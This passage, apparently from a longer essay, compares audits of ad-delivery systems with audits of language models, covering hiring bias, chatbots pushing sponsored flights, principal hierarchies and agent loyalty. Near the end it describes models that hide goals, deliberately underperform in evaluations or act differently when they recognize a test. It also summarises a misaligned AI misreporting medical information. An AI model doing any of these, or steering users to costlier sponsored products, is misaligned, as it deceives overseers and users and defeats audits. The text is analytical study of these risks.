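Auditors of language models use a method similar to paired ads. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) built 24,024 pairs of candidates for 6,006 real job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. Ad auditors can't get such a clean comparison, because the platform chooses who sees each ad.

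Audit results for models are less consistent than those for ads. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that models favoured women and minorities in some audits but penalised minority applicants in others with the same basic design. In another audit, the direction of the bias reversed between older and newer models. The paper argues that an audit's format can affect the result about as much as the bias it measures. If so, an auditor should vary the wording and the scoring scale before calling any pattern stable.

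### Assistants that serve several parties

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) finds that AI assistants mostly use adapted versions of the existing systems for buying and placing ads. Google's AI Overviews and Microsoft's Copilot draw eligible ads from ordinary campaigns and have no separate bidding. Ad delivery in these products could therefore be skewed even if the assistant's language model contributes nothing to the skew.

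Language models can also promote products. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gently steered 23 models towards sponsored products, and most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test on twelve models and added requests a customer could make, such as for a table. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open models and to zero in two from OpenAI.

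This case resembles the skewed ads, except that one principal had asked for the result. The company wanted to sell the expensive flight, and the customer would have preferred the cheap one. A clear ranking of principals can settle such a conflict. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes OpenAI's "chain of command", which puts the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. The paper warns that secret instructions from a company could breach an agent's legal duty of loyalty to the user. However, ranking instructions doesn't help when none of them covers the result.

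Agents that deal with outsiders have a gap of this second kind. Google's "Ask for Me", for instance, phones businesses to ask about prices for a customer. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that developers mostly train and test agents as if an agent served the person it is talking to. *Loyal Agents* (2026) likewise finds that training objectives don't specify how an agent should protect its principal while sharing the information a task requires. A small model trained to do this for the paper beat an earlier model twice its size on a test of loyalty.

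Loyalty in an agent is worth having, but it doesn't by itself prevent skewed outcomes. Each advertiser's bidding software already works only for that advertiser, and competition between two such programs produced the skew in the example of Ana and Ben. If thousands of loyal agents negotiated over flats or jobs, each could serve its principal well and the overall pattern could still be one that no principal wanted. This is a conjecture based on Dwork and Ilvento's theorem, and the studies of agent loyalty don't test it.

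### Where the comparison breaks down

An ad optimizer has no model of its auditor. The experiment worked because Facebook's software processed the invisible pictures as it would any others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if it merely pursues a stated objective that differs from what people want, and "strongly strategic" if it might manipulate people or resist correction. Ad optimizers are weakly strategic, although the companies that run them can anticipate an audit.

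Some language-model agents may be harder to test. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) discusses models that might hide their goals or deliberately do badly in evaluations. If a model can recognize an audit, comparing its responses to two matched applications may reveal little about how it treats candidates when it isn't being tested. Repeating the test with new candidates wouldn't help, because the model could recognize that test too.

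The other big difference is that the ad optimizer's objective is known in outline. Outsiders can't see Meta's predictions or bids, but they know the formula that combines them, so they can reason about what the software would do if prices or predictions changed. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies the harder case, in which a designer must delegate to an AI without knowing whether it shares the designer's aims. In its medical example, an aligned AI would reveal which patients need a treatment and a misaligned one would misreport it, so the designer has to limit the AI's information and discretion with both possibilities in mind. The ad auction doesn't call for that much suspicion, since predicted clicks and prices are enough to explain an all-male audience.
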